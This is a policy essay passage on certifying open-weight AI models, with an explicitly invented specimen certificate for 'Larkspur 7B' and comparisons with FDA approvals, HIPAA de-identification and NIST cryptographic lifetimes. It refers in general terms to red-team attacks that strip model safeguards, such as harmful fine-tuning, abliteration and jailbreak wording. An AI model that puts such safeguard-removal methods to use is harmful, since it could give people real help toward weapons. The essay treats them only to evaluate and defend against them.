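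Industry standards for cars and aircraft software set out how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough. Two certificates that both claim 95% confidence might therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

### Expert probabilities or a plain list

A certifier could either ask experts how likely the claim is to fail or list what nobody tested. The argument for a probability is that it helps people make decisions. A hosting site that reads a list of six untested attacks can't tell whether the certifier thinks they are far-fetched or likely to work next month. To give an estimate, experts also have to say exactly what would count as failure, and others can later check how often claims given a 10% chance of failure did fail.

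But experts on open models don't yet have a track record like that of weather forecasters, who learn each day whether the previous day's prediction was right. Nobody has followed a large number of certified open models for years. Averaging the experts' estimates can also hide disagreement. If half the experts say 1% and half say 39%, the average is 20%, which none of them believes. And a certifier who wants the developer's business again may choose experts who tend to give low numbers.

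Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates more reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. Their version used language models in place of the experts. Others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is an advantage over a private meeting. However, a procedure can give the same wrong answer every time, and language models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, but thought the attempt could improve a safety case.

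The list is more reliable because it contains facts about the evaluation. It also remains useful after release. If someone shows two years later that merging the model with another one makes it dangerous, a reader can check whether the certifier tested for that. A certificate should therefore always include the list. When several outside experts have each estimated a probability, the certificate should also give the range of their estimates, state the event they were judging, and note that the estimates are opinions.

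### A specimen certificate

The following certificate is invented, as are the model, the tests and all the figures. It uses the 34% exam score from above.

| Entry | Specimen text for Larkspur 7B, an invented model |
|---|---|
| File | Larkspur 7B, version 1.0. SHA-256 fingerprint: 7c1e…a94d (shortened here; a real certificate would print all 64 characters) |
| Dates | Tests ended on 18 December 2026. Issued on 4 January 2027 |
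| Claim | Even after fine-tuning within the budget below, this model gives people without training in biology no significant help in making a biological weapon. We treat a score above 40% on our private exam as a sign of significant help. We set that limit before testing. Guessing earns 25% |
| Attack budget | 60 attempts with five methods of fine-tuning. Each attempt used up to $5,000 of rented computing and ten days. Four engineers and two biologists worked for twelve weeks, using published scientific papers as training data |
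| Results | The most capable version answered 170 of 500 new questions correctly, or 34% (95% interval: 30% to 38%). With a tenth of the computing, the best score was 33% (29% to 37%) |
| What the exam may miss | Practical help that multiple-choice questions do not measure. Our biologists also questioned the most capable version for 40 hours and found no useful laboratory guidance |
| Known attacks not tested | Merging with another model; training on unpublished laboratory records; use together with a more capable model; any larger budget |
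| Future attacks | We looked for methods published up to 1 December 2026 and have tested none published since |
| Expert judgement | Seven outside experts estimated the chance that this claim will fail by 4 January 2029. Failure means that a repeat of our tests, with the same budget and the best methods then known, would produce a score above 40%. Median: 12%. Range: 3% to 35%. These are opinions, not test results |
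| If the claim fails | People without training in biology could get significant help with a weapon that might kill many people. We would withdraw this certificate and warn hosting sites, but nobody can recall the copies |

A developer might summarise all this as "Independent experts have certified Larkspur 7B as safe against biological misuse." An honest press officer could write that sentence, but it leaves out the budget, the date and the untested attacks. It also implies that the experts guarantee the model's safety, when one of them gave the claim a 35% chance of failing.

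A fair summary is only slightly longer: "In December 2026, testers who spent up to $5,000 per attempt could not raise Larkspur 7B's biology ability above their danger limit. Outside experts estimate about a 12% chance that better methods will do so within two years, and nobody can recall the model."

Some regulators would consider a 12% chance of being wrong far too high for a claim about biological weapons and refuse the release, which would be a reasonable use of the certificate. A model that exceeded the exam limit would not necessarily lead to an attack, but the harm described in the last entry is so large that even a modest chance of error matters. The same 12% might be acceptable for a claim about spam.

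EUCC has rules against misleading summaries. The holder of a certificate may advertise the product as certified only within the certificate's scope, and must stop when the certificate expires. Any label from the scheme that the holder puts on the product must show the level of resistance and a code that links to the full information. A certifier of open weights could require the same of a developer by contract, but the contract wouldn't bind a stranger who uploads an altered copy and keeps the word "certified" in its description. The fingerprint should therefore appear wherever the summary does.

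### How readers misread approvals

People often think an official approval means more than it does. FDA approval, for example, means only that the agency judged a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. In 2011, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, published an online trial of what Americans believe about prescription drugs. The trial had 2,944 participants, according to Medical Xpress's *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reports that 39% of them believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Many also thought approved drugs have no serious side effects.

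Schwartz and Woloshin then tested whether better wording helped by randomly assigning participants to different explanations and asking them to choose between drugs. Some participants were told that a drug may have been approved because it improves a surrogate marker, such as cholesterol, without proof that it prevents heart attacks. Others were told that the safety of a new drug is less certain. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes their conclusion that these brief explanations improved people's choices, and that "Nondirective explanations worked as well as directive ones", so telling people what to do about the uncertainty added nothing.

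Medical Xpress notes that the participants were making hypothetical choices, and someone with a real prescription may rely more on a doctor. Readers of an AI certificate would also include professionals at hosting sites and banks, who may understand it better than the public. Still, the misunderstanding is probably at least as likely with AI models, because most people have some experience of side effects but few have fine-tuned a model.

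In their slides *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, Schwartz and Woloshin separate uncertainty that applies to every new drug, such as its short track record, from uncertainties about a particular drug, such as a worrying sign of harm. AI certifiers could do the same. Every certificate for open weights would include the same sentence, perhaps "Nobody can recall this model, and attackers may succeed with methods we did not try." Doubts specific to the model would follow separately, for example that its test score was still rising when the testing budget ran out. If certifiers mixed the two, people who read certificates often might learn to skip both.

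Schwartz and Woloshin also designed a one-page summary of a drug's benefits and harms. They report in the abstract of *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) that most consumers understood the summary and that it improved their decisions in several studies, including national randomised trials. They were assessing their own design, but the result is encouraging for a table like the specimen, which also presents figures to non-specialists.

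Many people will never see the certificate. The National Academies' *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks* (2014) summarises a workshop where speakers pointed out that journalists often get their information about drugs mainly from FDA press releases. A certifier should therefore publish a short version with the certificate, because otherwise the developer will write one.

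### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A list of untested attacks helps buyers and regulators more than attackers, because buyers and regulators are less likely to know which attacks exist. An attacker already has the weights and can read the same research papers as the evaluators. He gains little from learning that they did not try merging the model with another, since merging is a common technique. The list could still show an attacker where to look, and this risk is more serious for open weights than for most software because the developer cannot repair the copies afterwards.

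The certifier can also describe an attack without explaining how to carry it out. EUCC allows a manufacturer to publish a shortened security target that leaves out proprietary technical details. The published version must still include the assumptions, threats and security objectives, along with everything readers need to understand the scope of the evaluation. Similarly, under *CEM:2022*, evaluators record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, but their account of the overall testing needs to give only the approach, the amount of testing and the results.

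For an open model, the public certificate should give the general type of each attack, its budget and its result. The training data, exact settings, exam questions and any dangerous answers should go in a confidential file that other qualified evaluators can inspect. Independent researchers outside that group can't fully check the work, but they can still attack the public weights and see whether they get a worse result.

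Sometimes even naming an attack would reveal too much, for example when the evaluators have thought of a cheap new method but have not had time to test it. They should test it before anyone publishes the weights. If it works and makes the model dangerous, they should refuse the certificate. If they cannot test it in time, they should delay the certificate, because leaving the method off the list would hide the most important uncertainty.

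## Whether conditional or expiring certificates make sense for public weights

The invented certificate for Larkspur 7B has no expiry date, although its experts gave the claim about a 12% chance of failing within two years. A certifier could add a date, as EUCC normally does by limiting certificates for security products to five years, or make the certificate conditional on the developer meeting continuing duties. Europe's conditional drug approvals do both, and they work because patients need further deliveries. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from anyone, so an expiry date can affect only people who still want something from the developer, the certifier or a regulator.

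### What exactly would lapse

Most of what a certificate states cannot lapse, because a test result stays true. But a reader in 2036 can conclude much less from a failed $5,000 attack in 2026, because the same money may buy a far larger attack by then and people may have found better tools for using an old model. A marginal-risk claim compares the release with what was public on one day, so it needs a date but no expiry. When a claim about the future expires, the issuer stops vouching for it, which is useful to a buyer who finds the certificate years later.

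Expiry has more practical effect on further releases than on weights already published. Developers often follow a model with corrected, smaller or compressed versions, and they control those weights until they publish them. If each new version needed a current certificate, an expired one would force a new evaluation while the developer could still change or withhold the weights. The benefit is limited to the risks the new version adds, because attackers can keep using the old one.

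A hosting site could stop offering a model when its certificate lapses, but people would know the date in advance and could download the model before then. The host would also have to decide what to do about modified versions. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. If an original model's certificate expired, removing every model derived from it would hurt many people whose models are harmless. A host would do better to show the lapse on the model's page and remove only models that new evidence shows to be dangerous.

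Expiry works best for regulated products. A supervisor can require a bank to use only models with a current certificate, so the bank must replace an expired model or pay for a new evaluation. This protects the bank's customers if, for instance, people have learned to bypass the model's safeguards with cleverly worded messages, but it does not restrict anyone running the same model at home.

### Time-limited certificates for health data

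The closest precedent is how American hospitals share patient records with researchers and companies. Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital may share records without the rule's restrictions once it has de-identified them by removing or blurring enough detail to hide whose they are. One permitted method is to have an expert determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small". The expert must consider other information that the recipient could reasonably obtain. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) sets no number for "very small" and acknowledges that the remaining risk "is not zero".

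The usual danger is that somebody links the records to a list of names. A hospital's table may omit names but give each patient's diagnosis, age, postcode and gender. A voter register gives names along with birth dates, postcodes and genders. If only one voter matches a row in the table, whoever links the two has probably learned that voter's diagnosis. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, gender and five-digit postcode is unique for more than half of US residents. With only the year of birth, gender and first three digits of the postcode, the figure is about 0.04%. The risk also depends on the price of the list of names. When HHS wrote its guidance, the voter register was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same table could be riskier in North Carolina.

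Such conditions change. The privacy rule does not require an expiry date, but HHS reports in section 2.4 of its guidance that some experts issue "time-limited certifications". The expert estimates how computing power and access to other data will change, then chooses a period during which the records should remain reasonably protected. In the example above, she might expect Wisconsin to put its register online within three years and certify the table for two years.

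When the period ends, an expert has to examine whether future releases to the same recipient, such as a monthly report, need different treatment. HHS says expiry "does not imply" that data people already have are no longer sufficiently protected, and those data may still be adequately de-identified. HHS describes this practice but does not impose it, since a general disclaimer says its guidance documents lack the force of law unless a statute or contract gives it to them.

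A certifier of open weights could adopt nearly all of the health data expert's approach. She too would forecast what attackers will be able to afford, and her expiry date would apply to the developer's next release but not to existing copies. Her job would usually be harder, though, because anyone can download public weights, whereas the health data expert can require a particular recipient to sign an agreement about how they use the data. An expiry date also affects a hospital that reports monthly almost immediately, but a developer may never publish another version of its model for the date to apply to.

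HHS is right that a certificate's expiry alone is not evidence about data already released. But nobody vouches for those data after the expiry date, and a reader could easily mistake the absence of bad news for reassurance. A certificate for open weights should state both points.

### Dated lifetimes in cryptography

Cryptographers also estimate how long protection will last. *Algorithm security lifetime*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as the estimated period during which data protected by an algorithm remain secure, provided nobody has obtained the key. NIST measures an algorithm's strength in bits. A strength of 112 bits means the best known attack needs about 2^112 operations, and each additional bit doubles that number.

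AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces NIST's 2020 timetable, under which organisations may use 112-bit algorithms to protect new data only through 2030. After that, they may still process data they protected earlier, which NIST calls "legacy use". So NIST, like HHS, uses the date to control new uses and makes separate allowance for what already exists.

An expiry date does not protect encrypted messages that a spy has already copied. The spy can store them until he has a computer that can read them, and the sender cannot strengthen the encryption on the spy's copy. A sender who needs secrecy until 2050 therefore has to choose, from the start, an algorithm that will last that long. Developers of open models are in much the same position, because the protection they choose at release has to last as long as the danger does.

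The dates are enforced through regulated products. SafeLogic's *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions* explains that a "disallowed" algorithm no longer counts as approved under the federal standards for cryptography. A company that wants to sell approved products has to replace the algorithm, but anyone else can keep running the old software.

NIST has also moved its dates. It had projected disallowing 112-bit public-key methods on 1 January 2031. According to a planning text that NAESB, the North American Energy Standards Board, reproduces, NIST then decided to discourage their use for digital signatures after 2030 and disallow it only after 2035. The later date would presumably spare organisations from changing twice, since they have to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms during those years anyway. So an expiry date may reflect users' convenience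 as well as a forecast about attackers. NIST (2026), a further report on the transition published on 27 October, is the place to check for current dates.

Barker and Barker's (2025) draft revision of NIST's general guidance on cryptographic keys handles changing dates by removing the time frames and referring readers to a separate publication. A certifier could similarly keep each certificate's current status on her website and print the address on the certificate, because people will copy the certificate along with the model and she can't update their copies.

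NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) says organisations may have to change algorithms because computers become more powerful or because the algorithms are broken. A timetable can allow for steady improvements in computing, but not for breaks, because nobody can predict when they will happen.

The encryption scheme SIKE shows how sudden a break can be. It was a candidate in NIST's search for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. Researchers had been able to study the underlying method since 2011, and in July 2022 NIST selected SIKE for a fourth round of study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a secret key from its smallest proposed version in about an hour, on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997 and had almost nothing to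 do with the price of computing, so a forecast of SIKE's lifetime based on that price would have been wrong by decades.

SIKE was still a candidate, so NIST could drop it before making it a standard. If somebody finds a comparable shortcut against a public model's safeguards, the certifier can only change what they say about the model.

### Calculating a date from the cost of an attack

Suppose the cheapest known attack on a model's safeguards costs $10,000 when the certifier issues the certificate, and she thinks too many people could afford it at $1,000. If the cost falls by a factor of f every year, it will be 10,000/f^t dollars after t years and will reach $1,000 after ln 10 / ln f years.

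| Yearly factor f | Years until the attack costs $1,000 | Years until it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Published trends give a rough range for f. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range was five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall would take 1.4 to 3.9 years. *Certified Safe* says, more loosely, that algorithms had improved about as fast as the computing power used in training had grown, which was more than fourfold a year. The price of using models has fallen faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. At a factor of 900, the $10,000 attack would cost $1,000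 after about four months.

These figures are only proxies for the cost of an attack. They measure the cost of training new models or of running the cheapest model that can do a job, but an attacker on a certified model works with one fixed file, so a better design for new models may not help him at all. He may also have costs besides computing. If $6,000 of a $10,000 attack pays an expert to collect training data and $4,000 pays for processors, a tenfold fall in computing prices reduces the total to $6,400. It won't reach $1,000 until the expert's work also becomes cheaper, which could happen quickly if AI systems can do that work.

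The $10,000 is only an upper limit. If someone already knows a cheaper attack, the true date is earlier than the calculated one and may have passed before the certificate was issued. If the evaluators never broke the safeguard, they have no starting figure, but they can still calculate how the cost of repeating their attacks will fall. At f = 3, an attack like the ones they ran for $5,000 would cost about $560 two years later.

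Strengthening a safeguard also delays the date by less than one might expect. Doubling the initial cost postpones it by ln 2 / ln f years, which is about seven and a half months at f = 3 and less than four months at f = 10.

One new attack can make the calculation irrelevant. Abliteration, for example, defeated a defence built to withstand fine-tuning, and a forecast based on the falling price of fine-tuning would have missed this. The certifier can therefore use the calculated date only as a deadline for her next review, not as a reason to promise that the safeguard will last until then.

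### Conditions the developer meets before publication

A certifier can enforce any condition that the developer has to meet before publishing, by withholding the certificate until it is met. Staged access is the most useful of these conditions. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American AI company, plans to do it. A small group first uses the model through the company's servers, then the public gets monitored access, and the company may release the weights later. The company also runs Tinker, a service where customers fine-tune a model but the company keeps the weights, so it can monitor what customers do, maintain safeguards and cut them off.

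The early stages give defenders a head start. If a model is good at finding software flaws, trusted organisations can use it to repair their own software before criminals have the model. Safety researchers can study how the safeguards fail, and the company can see what kinds of misuse occur. Thinking Machines says that each step depends on the evidence and that the sequence doesn't have to end with publication.

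The company had already released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, when it described this plan. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, and the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions were about as capable in the dangerous areas as open models that people could already download. The company has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt it, but it plans to publish such criteria later. A certifier can't check a condition without a threshold, so she would have to set one herself, for example that no version fine-tuned during a six-month trial may score above 40% on her biology exam.

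Casper and colleagues expect that a developer who offers hosted fine-tuning as a trial will usually let people train on whatever they like, to see realistic misuse. They reason that malicious users would then have little incentive to disguise their data. This may be right about people who want a model for spam, but someone who plans to make a weapon has a good reason to avoid a service that monitors its customers, especially if he expects to download the weights in six months. A trial that reveals little misuse is therefore weak evidence about the worst users. It is better evidence of what skilled, honest users can get out of the model, which the certifier needs to know for a capability claim.

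Test results become outdated during the trial because attacks get cheaper. An attack that cost $10,000 at the start costs about $5,800 after six months at f = 3, and about $3,200 at f = 10. The evaluators should therefore repeat their most successful attacks shortly before publication. A long trial also gives rivals time to publish an equivalent model. The Manhattan Institute cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed leaders by only four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If a rival does publish an equivalent model, the certifier would have to redo any comparison with what is already public. She shouldn't shorten the trial for that reason, since a rival's release isn't evidence of what this model can do.

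Developers could also try technical arrangements between closed and open release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's servers, so the user never holds the whole model. According to Casper and colleagues, this slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only tens of millions of weights, while large language models have billions.

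Casper and colleagues examined developers' technical reports, including those for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, and found no mention of staged deployment. Some developers may have used it without reporting it, but a certifier can't give credit for an undocumented trial.

### Duties after publication

Once the weights are public, the developer already has what it wanted from the certificate. If it then neglects its duties, the certifier can cancel the certificate, but a developer that has moved on to other work may not mind. Duties that apply after publication need to be tied to something the developer still cares about, such as money or permission for its next model.

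Retesting is the most valuable duty. NTIA observes that testing methods will have to change as models do, so a model that passed in 2026 may fail a better test in 2028. Hosts and business users would learn from the result whether the claim still stands. The certifier can run the test without the developer's help, but she can barely enforce a duty to pay for it once the weights are public. She could instead require the developer to deposit the money for five yearly retests before it publishes the weights.

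The developer may also have to notify hosts and known business users of new flaws, and the same contract could require it to keep a list of commercial partners to contact.

Funding research is worthwhile but makes a poor condition for a certificate. Thinking Machines has announced grants for work on defences, which could make later releases safer. If a developer stops paying such grants, its published model does not immediately become more dangerous. But if the certificate lapsed, readers would probably think someone had found a fault in the model. The certifier should therefore report a missed payment as a broken promise by the developer and leave the claim about the model unchanged.

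Conditions on the people who download the model are the weakest kind, because a claim that holds only if every user obeys the licence will soon be false. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### No routine renewal, tiers, or a schedule

*Certified Safe* argues against routine renewal because AI is advancing so quickly. It explains this only briefly, but presumably a new model will often have replaced the old one before renewal is due. It proposes continuous oversight instead. The developer and the regulator would repeat their tests with the best available methods, especially when new technology could make an existing model more powerful. The developer would report harm and near misses, while the regulator would carry out inspections and could suspend or revoke the certificate. A deployment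 card would list the only legal ways to use the model and could include a procedure for shutting it down.

That plan suits a closed model. For public weights, there is no procedure for shutting down every copy, and an inspector would have little to visit, but people can still repeat the tests. Yearly renewal would be wasteful for open models too, because it would mean re-examining every obsolete one. It is better to retest when something relevant happens, such as the publication of a much cheaper attack. The weakness is that nobody may notice the event, or everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Setting a fixed date for a short review would at least make one person responsible for checking.

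Özcan and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose sorting models into tiers by demonstrated safety. Most could still be fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials would get the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues would not require developers to withdraw existing models, many of which may be low-risk, and they accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

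With tiered access, an expiring certificate can control how widely a model is available. The developer can move the model up a tier when the evidence improves, but can move it back down only while the weights stay on its own servers. The certifier should therefore treat a download by verified researchers as a public release, much as WHO treats outdoor cages of gene-drive mosquitoes as a field release.

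The Manhattan Institute wants more open American models. It proposes giving the leading laboratories protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute acknowledges that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It argues that some models meet all three conditions, but that the range may be narrow.

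A release schedule would solve one problem with expiring certificates by guaranteeing the certifier another release to examine. A developer that wanted to keep its legal protection would then have a continuing reason to cooperate. The drawback is pressure to meet the deadline. If a developer has to release a model by June and the evaluators find a problem in May, everyone will be tempted to call the problem small. The schedule should therefore set the date of the evaluation and let a developer that acted in good faith keep its protection if its model fails.

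### Whether an expiry date suggests control that nobody has

A certificate marked "valid until January 2029" on a model's page does not mean that the model is safe until then or that somebody will remove it afterwards. Readers may assume both because an expiry date on a carton of milk or a passport tells people to stop using it.

The certifier could remove much of this confusion by avoiding the word "valid" and writing instead, "We will review this claim by January 2029. Whatever we find, existing copies will keep working." The review date is still worth including, because the developer has no reason to take down a favourable certificate and buyers might otherwise rely on it for ten years.

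An expiry date may also make the certifier too lenient, and better wording cannot prevent this. The FDA can reasonably approve a cancer drug on incomplete evidence because it can withdraw the drug later. A certifier with doubts about an open model might likewise grant it a two-year certificate and think she was being careful, but copies of the model will still exist in the third year. If she expects a dangerous attack to become affordable after 2.1 years, and that would be unacceptable, then publishing the model now is unacceptable. She should refuse the certificate if she would not issue it without an expiry date.

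She could make an exception when defenders can use the time to prepare. If a model is dangerous mainly because it can exploit flaws in current software, companies may repair most of those flaws within two years, which would make the model less useful to criminals. The date is then a deadline for the companies, and the certificate should list what they need to have done by then. Thinking Machines considers defenders' readiness in its release decisions but admits it doesn't yet know how to measure it. The exception is much harder to justify for biological weapons, where defences may take years.

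Expiry makes more sense for a refusal than for an approval. The developer still controls a model it has held back, and Thinking Machines points out that such a model can become less risky as defences improve. A refusal could lapse after a year or two, so an overcautious decision would not keep a useful model from the public for ever. The developer would then be entitled to a new evaluation, but not to automatic permission, since publishing the weights would still be irreversible.
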